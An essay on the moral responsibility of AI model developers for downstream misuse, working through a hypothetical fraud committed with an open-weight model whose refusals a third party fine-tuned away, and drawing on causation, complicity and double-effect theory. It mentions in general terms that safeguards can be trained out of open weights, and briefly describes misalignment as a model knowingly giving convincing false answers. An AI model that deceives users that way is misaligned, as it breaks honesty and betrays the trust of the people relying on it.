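# Moral responsibility of general-purpose model developers for downstream misuse

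## What does it mean to hold a developer responsible for someone else's misuse?

Some people use general-purpose AI models to commit fraud, harass others, break into computers or plan violence. Moral philosophers and ethicists of technology ask whether the company that made the model shares responsibility for these harms, and what it owed to possible victims before releasing the model. Older versions of the question concern scientists who publish dangerous findings and firms that export encryption. Hardly anyone doubts that a fraudster is to blame for the fraud. The disagreement is about the company, which supplied something the fraudster used but neither committed the fraud nor wanted it.

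Part of the disagreement is over what "responsible" means. Someone who calls a developer responsible for misuse may mean that its model contributed to the harm, that the company should have taken more care, or that it should pay for the damage. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) observes that reliance on AI tools can make it unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, the firms that deploy their models, and end users. Working out who could have done what requires some understanding of the technology.

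### How models reach the public

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks its developer did not choose. The same model may summarise a contract, write code and draft a letter to a landlord. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides how to release it. "Downstream" refers to what other firms and users do with the model after release.

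A general-purpose model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections. Engineers record the strength of each connection as a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs enormous quantities of text, images or sound through the network and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The result is a very long list of weights. Anyone with that list and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in a survey of AI risks with more than 100 expert contributors, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

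Changing a finished model takes far less than training one from scratch. It can be done by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model on radiological images. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse requests for help with crimes. These trained refusals are one kind of safeguard, a measure intended to prevent misuse. Other safeguards are filters that block harmful requests or answers, monitoring of accounts, and bans. But anyone who can fine-tune a model can also train the refusals out of it.

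The manner of release therefore matters a good deal. Bengio and colleagues describe a range from models no outsider can access to models whose weights, data and code are all free for any use. Most of the moral argument concerns two points on this range. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and people use it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor requests, refuse them, ban an account, or fix a flaw for every user at once. With open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machine, where the developer can't see how it is used, and nobody can recall the copies. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can remove one, which deters casual misusers but doesn't affect copies people have already saved.

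Open release gives researchers and small firms models they could never have afforded to train, lets people adapt those models to languages the big companies neglect, and lets users with sensitive data keep that data at home. The published models are also strong. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. But the safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. A malicious user can fine-tune the model on harmful examples, delete the code that filters its output, or undo the developer's safety training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this weakness among the misuse risks of open-weight models and adds another that bears on fraud. A company that hosts a model can attach watermarks or labels to what it generates, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave them off.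 The framework also says the largest open-weight models need so much hardware and expertise that the main worry is their misuse by well-resourced actors. A petty criminal would more likely use a smaller model.

### What counts as misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) classifies harms from AI partly by who, if anyone, intends them. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm, as when a hacker has it help with an attack on critical infrastructure. In an accident, nobody intends harm, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the model knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving convincing answers that its own processing marks as false.

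Shah and colleagues grant that real cases can mix these categories. Their definition of misuse also requires the harm to go against the developer's intent, a condition that is better dropped for moral purposes. It would exclude a company that released a model hoping to attract criminals as customers, which is the company one would most want to ask about. Misuse here therefore means any deliberate use of a model by a person to do wrong, and the developer's intent is a separate question.

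In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose model, teaches it to refuse help with fraud, and publishes the weights. A second party, the modifier, downloads them, fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing, and publishes the altered copy. A third, the fraudster, downloads that copy and uses it to message thousands of strangers, posing as a relative in sudden trouble, and to answer their replies. One thousand people pay $500 each, for a total of $500,000. The three parties have never had any contact.

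The story is realistic. Bengio and colleagues describe scams in which people sent money to impostors posing as loved ones, and they cite a study in which participants mistook OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute text conversation.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several things people mean when they call someone responsible. Porter, Ryan and colleagues at the University of York adapt his scheme to AI in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025), keeping four senses: causal, role, legal and moral.

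Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or biggest one. One test is the NESS condition, on which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In the fraud, one such set contains the published weights, the altered copy, the fraudster's work, the victims' trust and a means of payment. Without the weights, the rest of the set is not sufficient, so publishing them was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the modifier's copy. The fraudster might have managed with another model, but the one actually used is still a cause. Even the firm that carried the payments passes this test, so passing it settles very little about blame.

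Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position. A safety engineer has to run tests, and a manager has to make sure they happen. Porter and colleagues hold that a fair assignment of duties should be clear, suit the context, be within the actor's power and not conflict with the actor's other duties. In the example, the developer has no power to vet every person who will ever run a downloaded copy, so nobody could sensibly give it that duty. But it can find out in-house, before publication, how easily the refusals can be removed, so a duty to do that would meet the requirement about power.

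Legal liability means being open to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In common-law countries, a crime generally requires a forbidden act and a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, and helping with someone else's crime requires an intention to help. Negligence, a civil wrong, requires only a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope. A legal system may permit something immoral, such as forced labour, or forbid something morality may require, such as protest against an unjust ruler (Goetze, *Mind the Gap*, 2022). A court's ruling on a developer is therefore good evidence of how careful people have answered the question of responsibility, but it doesn't settle the moral question.

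Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to someone when it resulted from that person's voluntary agency, so that it makes sense to ask for their reasons. Someone is accountable for it when they also deserve resentment, rebuke or a demand for apology. Accountability requires attributability plus a failure to meet a moral duty or the ordinary standard of care and respect for others. A developer could therefore have to explain itself without being accountable, if its explanation is good enough.

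Porter and colleagues follow the prevailing view in philosophy that institutions, including companies, can have duties and deserve blame. They base this on the choices of the people who make up the institution. They exclude AI systems, which they say cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. In the example, blame can fall on the developer, the modifier or the fraudster, but not on the model.

A second distinction cuts across the four senses. Backward-looking responsibility is being answerable, and open to blame, for something that has happened. Forward-looking responsibility is having a duty to ensure that something does or does not happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives everyday examples. People who ask who is responsible when something has gone wrong want to know who was at fault, while people who say that a parent is responsible for a child mean that the parent has a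 duty. Legal liability is backward-looking, and role responsibility is mostly forward-looking.

Blame after the event often rests on a duty that someone neglected before it, so whether the developer is to blame for the fraud depends in part on what it owed people on the day of release. But if the developer had a duty to test the safeguards, it had that duty even if no fraud ever followed. Conversely, Goetze argues that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for harms their autonomous systems cause even where nobody deserves blame. That argument concerns harm with no human wrongdoer at the end of the chain, and it would need further support to cover a case like the fraud, where there is one.

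### The conditions for blame

Philosophers disagree about a great deal here, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) identifies three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have contributed causally to the outcome. The person must have known, or been able to consider, what might follow. And the person must have been free to act otherwise, which Goetze and Porter and colleagues discuss under the name of control. Applied to the example, they give this:

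| Party | Causal contribution | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Wrote to the victims and took the money | Complete | Could have stopped at any point |
| Modifier | Supplied a copy without refusals | Knew the refusals were gone, knew nothing of this fraud | Could have kept the copy private; little control after publishing it |
| Developer | Supplied the original weights | Could foresee misuse of this kind, knew nothing of the modifier or the fraudster | Complete until release, almost none afterwards |

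Blaming one party in the table does not leave less blame for the others. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) divides responsibility among developers, institutions and users, and warns that sharing it neither dilutes it nor makes the shares equal. Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people contribute. The fraudster meets every condition in the table. The other two parties are harder to judge, and the developer is the hardest.

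Whether a developer meets the knowledge condition depends on what exactly it had to know. If it had to foresee this fraud, by this person, against these victims, then it does not meet the condition, and nor would nearly any supplier of anything. If it had to foresee only that someone would strip the safeguards and that some people would use the resulting model for fraud, it is difficult to see how a developer could plead ignorance in 2026. Bengio and colleagues described both things in print, and their industry reviewers included Meta and OpenAI, which have published weights themselves. Goetze's statement of the condition favours the broader reading, since it requires only that the agent knew, or should have known, that the harm would or could result. Taken literally, however, "could" would also cover telephone makers.

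What people should have known also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. Worms were so new then that one could question whether he had been negligent, but that excuse would not be accepted today. A developer that published weights before anyone had shown how easily safeguards can be removed has something like the programmer's excuse, which a developer publishing weights now does not have.

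Suppose instead that the developer never looked into possible misuse. Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is itself blameworthy, and Goetze describes two of the positions. Michael Zimmerman holds that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier act they knew was wrong, as when a manager cancels a test while believing the company ought to run it. George Sher holds that people can be to blame without ever having been aware of doing wrong, if their ignorance came from the traits that make them who they are. A developer whose staff sincerely never thought about misuse would not be to blame on Zimmerman's view, but might be on Sher's if a company can be said to have such traits.

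Control raises a similar problem about timing. If control means intending the result, the developer had none, and the modifier probably had none either. Porter and colleagues ask only whether the actor could in practice have chosen not to be a cause. The developer could have, because nobody forced it to publish. By contrast, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), on the makers of AI hacking tools, treats reasonable foresight and sufficient power to prevent the harm as ordinary requirements for culpable blame. The developer had no such power when the fraudster set to work, but it had given that power up by publishing the model instead of keeping it on its own servers. Van de Poel and Sand, discussing the common assumption that nobody is responsible for what lies beyond their control, note that one can ask what kind of control each kind of responsibility requires.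 The developer is not to blame if blame requires control at the moment of harm, but it may be if control when it chose to publish is enough.

According to Porter and colleagues, even a developer that meets all three conditions is accountable only if it also fell short of a standard of care, and no agreed standard exists. Many developers publish a model card, a document describing the model and its intended uses, and some add a policy forbidding certain uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that model cards cannot allocate responsibility between the developer and those downstream. Bengio and colleagues likewise say it is unclear who should be held accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. The developer in the example trained its model to refuse, but the three conditions don't determine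 whether that was enough when it could foresee that someone would undo the training.

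## Does the user's free choice to do wrong clear the developer?

The developer in the running example trained its model to refuse requests for help with fraud. The modifier chose to undo that training, the fraudster chose to steal, and nobody forced either of them. The developer can therefore argue that only the modifier and the fraudster are responsible for the fraud.

### The last free act

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the idea behind this defence in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They asked why people single out one thing as the cause of an event when many things were necessary for it. A fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped cigarette, yet nearly everyone would name the cigarette as the cause. As Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense causation in the law*, Hart and Honoré found that people pick out departures from the normal course of events and free,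 deliberate human actions. They held that the "free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being" who means to exploit a situation breaks the causal connection between the harm and whoever created the situation. Philosophers call this intervening agency, and lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that comes between.

A later free act has this effect even when it was natural and probable, so a developer can keep the defence while admitting that it expected somebody to strip out the safeguards and somebody else to commit fraud. It would still be a cause only in the weak sense that it meets the NESS condition, as does the firm that carried the payments.

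The defence has moral appeal too. The fraudster deliberately chose to commit the fraud, and the victims have a complaint against that person that they could not have against a storm. Treating the fraudster as just another link between the weights and the lost money overlooks this. Tracing responsibility back no further than the last free act also lets people make and sell useful things without first vouching for everyone who might obtain them.

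Courts have sometimes reasoned this way. PastPaperHero, a study guide for law students, summarises *R v Kennedy* (2007), in which a man prepared heroin for an adult who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the victim's own choice broke the causal link. But that victim chose to risk his own life, while the people who lose $500 each to the fraudster never agreed to the risk, so the ruling is weak support for clearing someone whose product harms others.

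Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people share the intuition. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, had 90 people in Britain read a story in which Adam instructs Ben to attack a woman and she dies. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that the two men's shares add up to 100. Ben got 58 for causing the death and Adam 42, while the split for blame was 54 to 46. Participants treated the last person to act as more of a cause, but still gave Adam nearly half the blame. Adam wanted the attack, and later studies in the series found that intention mattered more than closeness to the harm. A developer that doesn't want its model used for fraud would presumably get a smaller share than Adam did.

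Evidence of how people think doesn't show that they are right. Summers reads Hart and Honoré as explaining how judges reason, without justifying it. John Gardner, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Causation in the Law*, identifies the main difficulty. An account of a harm is plainly incomplete if it leaves out the person who acted later, but it is harder to see why including that person should exclude anyone else.

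One answer is that free choices have no causes, so people can influence one another's free acts but never cause them, since the other person might always have chosen differently. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, traces this view to Hart and Honoré and the legal scholar Sanford Kadish. He thinks it conflicts with what we know about brains, and gives two cases against it. In one, a man who wants his enemy dead asks a friend to kill him, believing there is a 60 per cent chance that the friend will agree, and the friend does it. In the other, the man builds a machine that works 60 per cent of the time, and it kills the enemy. Bazargan-Forward argues that the man is responsible for the death on the same basis in both cases.

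I find it hard to deny that the man is to blame, but he wants his enemy dead. Suppose instead that he built the machine for some good purpose, knowing that it would occasionally kill someone. Whether he is to blame then depends on how useful the machine is and how carefully he built it. The pair of cases therefore shows that someone else's free act does not always clear the person who acted earlier, but it leaves open whether a developer without bad intentions did anything wrong.

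### When the earlier person still answers

Even people who accept Hart and Honoré's principle recognise exceptions, including one for those who were supposed to prevent the later act. In the English case of *Dorset Yacht* (1970), which Gardner discusses, a government department took young offenders on an outing to the seaside, where they vandalised yachts. Gardner explains that such predictable conduct may well not break the chain of causation, and that the department is then directly responsible for the damage. Supervision was partly meant to prevent the vandalism, so the department can hardly cite the vandalism as a defence.

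A developer might fall under this exception if it had a duty to guard against fraud. Training the model to refuse doesn't prove that the developer had this duty, because people often take precautions they don't owe anybody. But the developer can't show that it had no such duty merely by pointing out that the fraudster acted freely, because the young offenders also acted freely.

English judges have no single test for these cases. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports a judgment that took four questions from a standard textbook. They ask whether the later conduct reduced the original wrong to a mere part of the history, whether it was deliberate or wholly unreasonable, whether it was foreseeable, and whether it was wholly independent of the first person. The fraudster acted deliberately and independently, which favours the developer, but the fraud was foreseeable, which counts against it. All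 four questions also assume that the first person did something wrong, and it is disputed whether publishing the weights was wrong.

Supplying the means to someone known to intend harm is another exception, though it works differently. Gardner considers a seller whose gun a killer uses. Hart and Honoré hesitate to call such a sale a cause of the death in the full sense, particularly if the killer could have found another gun. Criminal law may still hold the seller to account as an accomplice to the killer's crime. So even if the fraudster's free act means the developer did not cause the fraud, the developer may still be complicit in it.

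Gardner also suggests that people bear more of the risk of what others do when they give them a reason to do it than when they merely give them an opportunity. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives fraudsters an opportunity. If it advertised the model as good at impersonating people's relatives, it would come closer to giving them a reason.

### Doing, enabling and allowing

Much of the disagreement so far is about how supplying someone who does harm differs from doing harm oneself and from standing by. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke gives an example of each in a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, edited by Rappert and Selgelid (2013). A driver whose brakes have failed swerves away from some children and hits a pedestrian. The driver does harm, though for a good reason. A bartender serves a customer who later drives drunk and kills someone. The bartender enables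 the harm by supplying part of what made it possible. In the third example, the Gestapo threaten to kill a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. By staying silent, that person allows the killing but gives the killers nothing they need for it.

Most people judge enabling less harshly than doing. Bazargan-Forward offers two explanations. Supplying a weapon is less likely to result in a crime than pulling the trigger, so the supplier takes a smaller risk with the victim's life. And a person who can torture someone face to face must have a cruelty that we can't safely attribute to whoever sold the equipment.

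These explanations only partly fit a developer. Publishing weights does reveal less about character than lying to a frightened parent. The point about risk holds for any one user, but a developer supplies many users. An enabler can also contribute to far more harm than any one wrongdoer causes, since a hundred fraudsters might use the same altered copy of a model.

Enabling a harm is still worse than merely allowing it. Uniacke argues that someone who has supplied the means of a harm has a stronger duty to try to prevent it than a bystander has. A rival company with no part in the fraud might do well to warn the public about it, but the developer has a particular reason to act because its own model is being used. Once the weights are public, however, the developer can do very little, so most of its effort at prevention has to come before release.

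### A shopkeeper and three burglars

"Enabling" ranges from selling a kitchen knife to handing a murderer a gun, and theories of complicity are meant to identify which enablers are to blame. A simple case helps to compare them. A shopkeeper sells crowbars to three men, who all go on to commit burglaries. The first is a stranger who says nothing about his plans, the second asks which model will open a patio door with the least noise, and the third tells her that he is going to burgle number 12 that night.

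Christopher Kutz's account in *Complicity* (2000) is about harms that groups do together. According to Peter Levine's notes on a talk, *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Kutz began from two common-sense assumptions: that people are responsible for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could control whether it happened. Each member of a large group can often truthfully deny having made a difference or having had control. Bazargan-Forward describes hundreds of criminals who each send a small donation to a fund for hiring an assassin. The fund collects far more than it needs, so no single donation makes a difference. It would be absurd to conclude that no donor is to blame.

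Kutz looks instead at what each person intended. Every donor has a participatory intention, which *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* explains as an intention to do one's part in something the group does together. Anyone who acts on such an intention is accountable for the collective wrong, however little the contribution achieved.

The shopkeeper doesn't intend to take part in a burglary with the stranger or the man with the patio door. Even with the declared burglar, she may intend only to sell a crowbar. If so, she doesn't meet Kutz's test, although she knowingly made a difference. She would meet it if she had agreed to take a share of the proceeds, because she would then be doing her part in the burglary. The developer is further from meeting it, because it has never heard of the modifier or the fraudster and intends nothing together with them. The modifier would meet it if he had published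 the altered copy as a contribution to a group of fraudsters.

A seller who escapes Kutz's test is not necessarily innocent, because Kutz was writing about membership of groups and there may be other ways to share in a wrong. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, accepts Kutz's principle as a starting point, even for collective wrongs such as genocide, but argues that it needs expanding. An account that starts from contribution and knowledge is more useful for suppliers.

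### Complicity by degrees

Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) gives such an account. It discusses, among others, humanitarian workers who may have to supply a warlord to feed people who would otherwise starve. In a précis of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they first distinguish complicity from two things that people confuse with it. Partners who commit a wrong together are all principals, and each bears full responsibility. People whose involvement has no effect on the wrong, such as someone who pardons it long afterwards, may behave badly without being complicit. An accomplice, by contrast, makes a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits.

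Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, set out the minimum conditions. The contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental. The contributor must know about, or be culpably ignorant of, both the contribution and the wrongness of what it contributes to. The contributor need not want the wrong to happen.

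Beyond that minimum, blame varies with four things. They are the badness of the wrong (B), how far the contributor acted voluntarily and knowingly (R, for responsibility), the size of the contribution (C), and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose (S). Joseph Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

If R is zero, the whole sum is zero, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is blameless. If S is zero, the first part remains, so a seller who doesn't care what happens can still be to blame. Suppose a burglary has a badness of 0.5 and selling the crowbar counts as a contribution of 0.4. These figures and the others below are arbitrary, but they show how the parts combine.

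| Customer | R | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man asking about patio doors | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Declared burglar, indifferent shopkeeper | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Declared burglar, shopkeeper who wants him to succeed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The order seems right, but badness oddly affects only the first part of the formula. A shared purpose would add 0.5 whether the crime was shoplifting or murder, unless S already reflects how bad the purpose is. The formula is more useful as a list of what matters than as a means of calculation.

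The man with the patio door is the most instructive customer because the shopkeeper suspects he is a burglar but doesn't know it. He might be locked out of his own house. Even with the declared burglar, it is unclear whether she knows he will commit the crime, since he could change his mind on the way. *Beyond the Present-Fault Paradigm* discusses whether a helper can "know" the details of a crime that the other person has not yet committed, and proposes asking whether the helper intended that person to go on to act with the required state of mind. That is a demanding test for criminal guilt, but culpable ignorance seems enough for moral blame. If the shopkeeper could have settled the matter with one question and preferred not to hear the answer, she can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't know.

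American criminal law is more lenient towards suppliers than Lepora and Goodin. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that prosecutors must generally show that an accomplice acted with the purpose of making the crime succeed. In 2014 they charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, then dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had treated those pharmacies like its other customers. In contrast, staff at the website Backpage had edited advertisements to disguise what was for sale and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Prosecutors charged seven people involved in Backpage with offences that included facilitating prostitution. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others on at least some of the charges. There are good reasons to require proof of purpose before sending anyone to prison,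 but it is still wrong to sell a crowbar to a man who has just said which house he plans to break into.

Under Lepora and Goodin's account, the hardest question about the developer in the fraud case is whether it knew enough to be complicit. It published the weights voluntarily but doesn't share the fraudster's purpose. Its contribution is some way from the harm, since the modifier and the fraudster both acted in between, but it is also irreversible, which Lepora and Goodin think makes a contribution weightier. The developer is like a shopkeeper who has sold ten thousand crowbars and knows that a few customers are burglars, but not which ones. If such general knowledge counts, the developer is complicit to a low degree. If it doesn't, the developer is complicit only if it was culpably ignorant of something more specific, such as how quickly an amateur could remove the refusals.

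The modifier's blame is easier to judge because he removed the model's refusals himself and so knew they were gone. Unless he had a good reason to publish the modified model, as a security researcher might, he is more to blame than the developer.

In Reagle's example, a researcher improves a facial recognition algorithm that others later put to harmful use. She has contributed to the harm but may not be blameworthy at all. Consultants who customise and install a biometric system so that an oppressive government can track innocent people are full partners in the wrong. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model is much more like the researcher, but it would become more like the consultants if it adapted the model for a customer whose harmful plans it knew about.

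Stanbury and colleagues stress that complicity makes someone blameworthy only *pro tanto*, meaning to some extent and before weighing everything else. Feeding the warlord's soldiers may still be the best thing to do if many people would otherwise starve. A complicit person still owes some response, such as reducing the contribution, openly justifying it, or raising objections.

### "We intended only the good uses"

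A developer may reply that it published the model for the students, translators and small firms who would benefit, and that it regrets the fraud. The doctrine of double effect is the traditional theory of when such a justification succeeds. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who held that private individuals must never intend to kill but allowed killing in self-defence, because the defender intends to save a life and only foresees the attacker's death.

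As Uniacke sets it out, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible on four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect comes from the act directly, and not by way of the bad effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

One test of whether someone intended a bad effect is whether their plan would have succeeded without it. The driver whose brakes failed would have been glad to miss the pedestrian, but someone who grabs a passer-by as a human shield needs the passer-by to be there.

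The developer does well on the first three conditions. Publishing a model isn't wrong in itself, the company would lose nothing if nobody committed fraud with it, and the help a student gets with an essay doesn't come from the fraud. A company that released a model hoping to attract criminals as customers would fail the test, since part of its income would depend on their crimes.

Uniacke sees no reason in principle why the doctrine of double effect shouldn't apply when the bad effect is another person's act. The bartender is her closest parallel to a dual-use case, where the same knowledge or technology can serve good and seriously harmful ends. But she doesn't think dual-use cases are typical examples of double effect. The driver can see that the pedestrian will almost certainly be hurt, and hurt directly. A scientist deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding often can't tell how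 likely misuse is, and it will happen only if someone else chooses it.

It does not follow that the scientist has less to answer for. According to Uniacke, if people could reasonably foresee a later person's harmful act and supplied the means or opportunity for it, they must take that act into account and are open to blame for it unless they have a justification or excuse. Intending only good uses does not release them from this. The developer seems to meet both conditions, at least if it is enough to foresee this kind of fraud rather than this particular fraud.

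The doctrine also requires more than good intentions. Anyone who could achieve the good effect without the bad one ought to do so, and Uniacke's driver must at least sound the horn to warn the pedestrian. A developer can likewise try to reduce the harm before it publishes a model, for instance by finding out how easily users can remove the model's refusals and making that harder.

The main dispute is over the fourth condition. In fuller statements of the doctrine, a bad effect that is certain weighs more heavily than one that is merely probable. Suppose that 10,000 people download the weights and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of using them for fraud. The developer should expect about ten fraudsters, and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 22,000, so it can't describe the fraud as a remote possibility. It can argue that the benefits to the other 9,990 or so users justify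 the harm, and that it could not have provided those benefits more safely. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, think intentions are irrelevant to whether an act is permissible, but they too would weigh the benefits against the harms.

### Does everyone then answer for everything?

Defenders of Hart and Honoré can ask what ends responsibility if a later free act doesn't. The fraud needed a laptop, an internet connection, the teacher who taught the fraudster to write and the parents who raised the fraudster. Each has a place in what Gardner, borrowing another scholar's phrase, calls the "infinite stream" of consequences. Counting omissions as causes makes the problem worse. In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, Sartorio (2004) describes the familiar problem that if I promise to water your plant and my failure to do so causes its death, then the Queen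 of England's failure to water it seems to be a cause as well.

Most of these people can be cleared of responsibility without appealing to the fact that someone else freely acted last. The parents and the teacher could not have foreseen the fraud, and the Queen never promised to water the plant. Uniacke's two conditions and Lepora and Goodin's minimum conditions also limit who is responsible, but they do so based on what people supplied and what they knew or should have known, not on who acted last.

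This still leaves telephone companies, banks and laptop makers, which all know that some of their customers are criminals. The best reply is that responsibility comes in degrees. Gardner describes two ways to compare causal contributions, by how much a small change to each contributor's act would have changed the outcome and by how probable each act made the outcome. A laptop maker contributes little to fraud by either measure, since a slightly different laptop would have served equally well and hardly any laptops lead to fraud. A developer whose model wrote convincing replies to a thousand victims may have contributed a good deal more.

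Responsibility need not be a fixed total divided among the people involved. Sartorio imagines a chemical plant where two workers in separate rooms must press their buttons at the same moment to prevent an explosion, but each decides to go on reading a magazine. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, so each could try to use the other's failure as an excuse. Sartorio replies that two wrongs cannot cancel each other out, and that the workers share responsibility. If the second button had jammed, the first worker would have been lucky and not responsible for the explosion. So a mechanical failure excuses the worker but another person's wrongdoing doesn't, which is nearly the reverse of Hart and Honoré's principle. The workers had the same duty and neglected it at the same time, whereas the fraudster took advantage of something the developer had done earlier. The case therefore doesn't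 show that the developer shares the blame, only that someone else's wrongdoing is not always an excuse.

Suppliers can know in advance what they will have to answer for under a rule that stops at the last free act, but not under one that holds them responsible "to a low degree." It is also unclear how to add up low degrees. Lepora and Goodin's formula measures blame for contributing to one wrong, while a developer may contribute slightly to thousands. If the small amounts add up, a careful company with a popular model could end up more blameworthy than any of the fraudsters, but if they don't, a developer would have no more to answer for after ten thousand frauds than after one. I think the developer should be judged on its single decision to publish, when it should have weighed all the harm it could expect together.

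## Does having many legitimate uses excuse the maker of a general-purpose model?

A general-purpose model has many good uses that its developer can weigh against the harm it expects from a release. Developers often think these uses both outweigh the harm and excuse them entirely, because the maker of an all-purpose tool is no more responsible for its misuse than a paper mill is for blackmail letters.

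Jeremy Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, argues this way against a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of large models. Howard, who runs the AI company Answer.AI, compares a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser, whose creators can't ensure that nobody does harm with them. He says that if the law holds such creators liable, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will be able to make general tools. He would rather see rules for the use of AI in risky fields such as healthcare and criminal justice.

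By the time an analysis for the California Assembly appeared, the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, which weakened the point about small companies. Governor Newsom vetoed it anyway, but similar arguments come up whenever legislators consider making AI companies liable. The R Street Institute's *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy* claims that under a proposed federal law, Google would be liable for tax fraud if someone used its Gemini model to correct the arithmetic and grammar in fraudulent tax documents. That does sound absurd, since Google would have given an honest taxpayer the same help.

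Howard is right that developers can't rule out every misuse. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) cites the computer scientist Ed Felten, who called the belief that they can the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". The paper adds the example of a toaster, which can't design a bioweapon but can't do much besides make toast. Nobody knows how to build a computer or a model that keeps all its flexibility and loses only the harmful uses.

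Developers can't prevent all misuse, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so they have no duty to prevent all of it. Howard needs the stronger conclusion that they have no duty to prevent any misuse. That doesn't follow, since a landlord who can't make a building burglar-proof still ought to fit locks.

### Rules for uses, rules for models

Legal scholars Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) make a more careful version of the argument in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They contrast general-purpose models with systems built for one task, such as screening job applicants. All systems of that kind raise similar worries about fairness and due process, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model may write children's stories for one customer and computer code for another, and the dangers of these uses have little in common. Nearly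 all the common features a legislator can find are technical, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and these are poor guides to harm. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regulating uses and their effects.

This is a good reason to doubt that one rule could fit every model, but it is a point about where to aim legislation, and a duty can exist even if it is hard to write into law. Wang and colleagues also want regulators to look at the whole chain of risk behind a harmful use, which includes the developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the firm using an AI system may not know about risks its suppliers built in. It therefore proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the user still the main responsible party.

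Regulating uses does little to prevent deliberate misuse. Fraud is already a crime everywhere. The person who messaged a thousand strangers in the running example broke the law with the first message, and another rule against using AI for fraud would probably not have stopped them. The developer and the modifier could have made the fraud harder, but a policy that regulates only uses places no obligation on either.

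### Why should good uses cancel bad ones?

In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find the argument that a technology's many uses excuse its maker intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection. They ask why a technology's other uses should override its harmful ones. A restaurant that poisons one table can't defend itself by pointing out that its other customers didn't get sick. Grimmelmann and Widder think the argument is persuasive in some circumstances, which they explain using six factors, and they assess generative AI by the same factors.

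One possible solution to the puzzle is that the good uses justify the risk. This is a sensible defence, but it differs from Howard's. Justifying an act means showing that it was right, all things considered, while excusing someone means showing that they aren't to blame even if the act was wrong. To use the good uses as a justification, the developer has to weigh them against the harm, as the doctrine of double effect also requires, and their number alone doesn't matter. A model with ten thousand trivial uses and one catastrophic use would be hard to justify.

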